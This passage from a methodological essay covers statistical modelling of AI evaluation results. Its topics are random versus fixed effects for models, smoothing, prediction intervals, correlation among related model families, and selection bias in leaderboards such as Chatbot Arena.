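The correction also mattered for real results from six small open models, which scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. A first version of the regression had a random effect for the subject but not for the question. Its standard error for a difference between two AI models was 1.57 points, almost as large as if they had answered different questions. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30.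 The regression still has no subject-by-model term, so its results apply only to questions from these 14 subjects.

Messing and Kuhn and Couch also treat AI models as fixed. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) does the same when comparing search systems built on language models, and gives random effects to the datasets and queries. The estimators in a simulation study are fixed for the same reason. Gilbert and Miratrix chose three that a researcher might have to decide between, and nobody needs the average performance of all possible estimators. But an estimator is a formula that stays the same, whereas developers replace their AI models every few months. Readers of a safety report may therefore want to draw conclusions about the next release, which fixed effects do not allow.

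### Smoothing noisy scores

An evaluator can also use random effects to correct for luck in a ranking. The AI model with the best score is often both good and lucky, so it will probably score worse if the test is repeated. Random effects account for this by pulling every score towards the average.

The variance between the average scores of Mandujano Reyes's six AI models was 4.45 times what noise alone would produce, so about 22% of it (1/4.45) was noise. Smoothing would move each score 22% of the way to the average of 26.4%, reducing the gap between best and worst from 5.3 points to 4.1.

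Uppadhyay and colleagues used random interactions to smooth the estimates, because separate fixed estimates for hundreds of combinations would have been unstable. This smoothing does not require random sampling, just as it does not for AILuminate's hazard categories.

Smoothed scores are less suitable for a public ranking, because each AI model's score depends on which others the evaluator tested. Smoothing would lower the score of the best of the six models from 29.1% to 28.5%. In a panel averaging 40%, the same amount of smoothing would raise its score to 31.5%, even though its answers had not changed.

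### Predicting AI models outside the panel

Many safety claims are about AI models in general, for example that a certain jailbreak works or that refusals are weaker in some languages. Suppose a jailbreak raises the violation rates of five AI models by an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 8 points across the models. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the evaluator ran enough items to measure each increase exactly.

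The average increase for those five AI models is then exactly 10 points. As an estimate for the population they represent, that average has a standard error of 8/√5, or 3.6 points. With five models, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval runs from about 0 to 20 points. The prediction interval for a sixth AI model is much wider, from −14 to +34 points.

The regression needs a random slope to produce these intervals, because the effect of the jailbreak varies between AI models. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect AI models' judgements, gives each of 12 AI models a random intercept but estimates one effect for all of them. Its very small p-values are so no evidence about other AI models, and the author sensibly does not extrapolate to untested families. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, tried two versions with separate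 slopes for each AI model. Both gave singular fits, in which a variance is estimated as zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1, so the paper reports a regression with random intercepts only.

Other researchers use random effects for AI models to measure variation or to predict missing results. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* treats AI providers as random to estimate their share of the variance. Bulut treats AI models as random to predict results for untested pairings of models and scaffolds.

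A small panel gives very little information about this variation. If *M* independent AI models have normally distributed levels, and the evaluator knows each level exactly, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation depends only on *M*.

| AI models in the panel | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
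| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

If the estimated standard deviation across five AI models is 8 points, the true value could be anywhere from 5 to 23. Adding more items would not narrow this range, because the calculation already assumes that each AI model is measured perfectly.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the November 2026 tutorial on AI ratings of language learners' answers, shows the same imprecision in its simulated example. The interval given earlier for the variance between its three AI models corresponds to a standard deviation in strictness of 0.14 to 2.03 marks on a 0-to-5 scale. For the four prompt wordings, the range is 0.13 to 1.00. These results cannot show whether a fourth AI model would be about as strict as the others or two marks stricter.

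The tutorial uses generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources and predicts how reliable an average over several raters would be. With four wordings, three AI models and one run of each combination, the reliability for ranking answers is 0.93 if the AI models are treated as random and 0.98 if they are treated as fixed. The higher figure applies only if those three AI models will do all the marking.

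### Related AI models

Even a large panel may contain few independent AI models. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. A new version of a model also often starts from the previous one.

If the levels of *M* AI models have the same variance and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average grows by a factor of 1 + (*M* − 1)*r*, as it does for related questions about one passage. The panel is then worth only

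*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Twenty AI models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about two. Adding more AI models with the same correlation could never raise this effective number above 1/*r*, which is exactly two.

The usual standard error does not reflect the problem because it is calculated from the spread between the AI models. Anything the models share moves them all together and adds nothing to that spread. For the 20 AI models, the calculated standard error would be too small by a factor of 4.6.

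*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* gives an example of such a shared error. In its main experiment, all 15 AI models overestimated quantities on average, although for five of them the overestimate could have been due to chance. Averaging the 15 models' estimates left an error as large as the typical model's, whereas averaging would have shrunk independent errors almost fourfold. The direction of the error depends on the questions, however, as the AI models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion.

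### Similar mistakes and similar overall scores

Most published correlations between AI models describe their mistakes on individual items, not *r*, the correlation between their overall levels. Two models can fail on the same items even though one fails far more often, or have equal violation rates but fail on quite different items.

The distinction matters because the regression already has a term for shared mistakes. If some prompts are hard for every AI model, the item effect *d*ⱼ absorbs that shared difficulty and cancels in a paired difference. Any extra similarity between particular models remains in the item-by-model interaction. Item effects cannot absorb a correlation between the models' overall levels, but that correlation affects only claims about models outside the panel.

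The evidence on shared mistakes is plentiful but mixed. In the numerical-estimate study, two AI models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. A few extreme questions inflate this, and more robust measures give 0.64 to 0.67. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike (0.833 within families, 0.825 otherwise). Models of the same generation were more alike (0.871 against 0.824, p = 0.02), but this was one of many exploratory tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so models can make similar mistakes without sharing a developer.

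*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covered enough AI models to separate several influences on how often they give the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 349 AI models, two AI models gave the same wrong answer to 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate, and a shared architecture added 7.6. On another leaderboard, of 71 AI models, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either AI model's accuracy added about 5.5. Two closely related versions of Llama gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong.

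The effect of accuracy may arise because accurate AI models really are converging, but errors in the answer key could also contribute. These errors make up a larger share of an AI model's apparent mistakes when it makes few real ones.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared mistakes from the way AI models write. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately. After adjusting for length and the mix of characters, they found that models with less similar writing shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

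Tieman and Markou also tested PhyloLM, a method that infers how AI models are related from the first four characters of their replies. On the 30 models still available, PhyloLM did not improve the prediction once they had accounted for their own measure. This is only weak evidence that ancestry is unimportant, because PhyloLM works best on raw continuations of a text, and they could reach the models only through chat services, where replies often open with a standard greeting or phrase.

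Evidence on overall levels is much scarcer. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested 35 open models from nine families, some with reasoning both on and off, on school mathematics in 15 languages. Their logistic regression includes a random effect for each family, so that versions from the same family are not treated as independent observations. After adjusting for size and reasoning, they found a standard deviation in log-odds of 1.31 between families and 0.73 between AI models within a family.

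These figures imply that the overall levels of two AI models in the same family have a correlation of

1.31² / (1.31² + 0.73²) = 0.76

If the families were equally large, the 35 AI models would count as about 11 independent ones. This estimate is rough because, with only nine families, the standard deviation between them could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.5 by the calculation used for small panels. The family effect also includes differences in release date and training method. Safety scores may not be as similar within families, since a developer can change refusal training without changing mathematical ability.

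### How AI models get onto a leaderboard

Developers can also choose which AI models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena from January 2024 to April 2025, using records of two million votes on 243 public AI models. They found that the organisers let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own AI models in Chatbot Arena.

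To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one AI model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine others between them. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing but gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

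We can make a separate estimate from the identical copies, whose 95% intervals extended about 21 points to either side. That implies a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between them could easily be chance. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and a developer who releases that variant has chosen a better AI model. New votes collected after the choice would show how much of the lead was luck.

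Selection also biases a random effect for AI models. When developers test several models privately and publish only the best, the published models are not typical of those they build. The best of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, and its standard deviation is about half that of a single draw. A regression fitted to such models would overestimate the population's average and underestimate its spread.

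AI models also leave leaderboards selectively. Singh and colleagues found that the organisers had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 AI models to voters, usually without announcing it. Of these, 64% were open-weight or open-source. A safety benchmark that relied on voluntary entries could have both problems, since a developer has little reason to submit an AI model it expects to do badly.

### Possible repairs

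Evaluators can add a random effect for each model family to support claims about AI models in general, as Enevoldsen and colleagues did. The models within families then need random effects too, because a fixed effect for every model would leave no variation for the family effect to explain.

The variances from the mathematics test also show that adding families to a panel improves precision more than adding AI models within each family. With 35 AI models spread evenly over nine families, the standard error of the average level is 0.45 in log-odds. Doubling the number of AI models in each family would reduce it only to 0.44. Testing one AI model from each of 18 families would reduce it to 0.35, with about half as many AI models as the original panel.

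When comparing named AI models, the evaluator can keep their fixed effects and add a family-by-item interaction for weaknesses shared within a family. In the earlier worked example with 200 items and five runs, the item-by-model variance was 0.04 and the standard error of a paired difference was 0.023. If half of the item-by-model variance were shared within families, the standard error would fall to 0.018 for two AI models from the same family and stay at 0.023 for two from different families.

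Grouping AI models into families is crude when a model borrows from several others. Evolutionary biologists have a similar problem when they compare species. Because closely related species resemble each other, they use a matrix that gives the expected correlation for every pair, based on how much ancestry the two share. An evaluator could put a similar matrix into the regression. If two of three AI models have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is uncorrelated with both, the three count as about two independent models.

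Choosing the matrix is the difficult part. Tieman and Markou's measure predicts which AI models share wrong answers, but that doesn't show that it predicts which models have similar overall safety scores. PhyloLM's weak results are another reason for caution about using inferred ancestry.

Whatever structure the evaluator chooses should predict the scores of AI models that were not used in the fit. Enevoldsen and colleagues left out one language at a time and predicted each AI model's accuracy in it to within 6 points on average. But the regression had already seen that AI model in the other 14 languages, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would predict new AI models. A better test is to leave out a whole family of AI models, refit the regression and predict the missing scores.

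Leaving out one AI model at a time would be too easy a test, because other models from its family would remain in the data. Based on the published variances, the typical error would be about 0.73 in log-odds for an AI model from a known family, compared with 1.5 for one from a new family. If the regression predicted an accuracy of 50%, an AI model one typical error above the prediction would score 67% in a known family and 82% in a new one. Leaving out a whole family at a time would be a stricter test, but this dataset has only nine families, all from developers who publish their models' weights.
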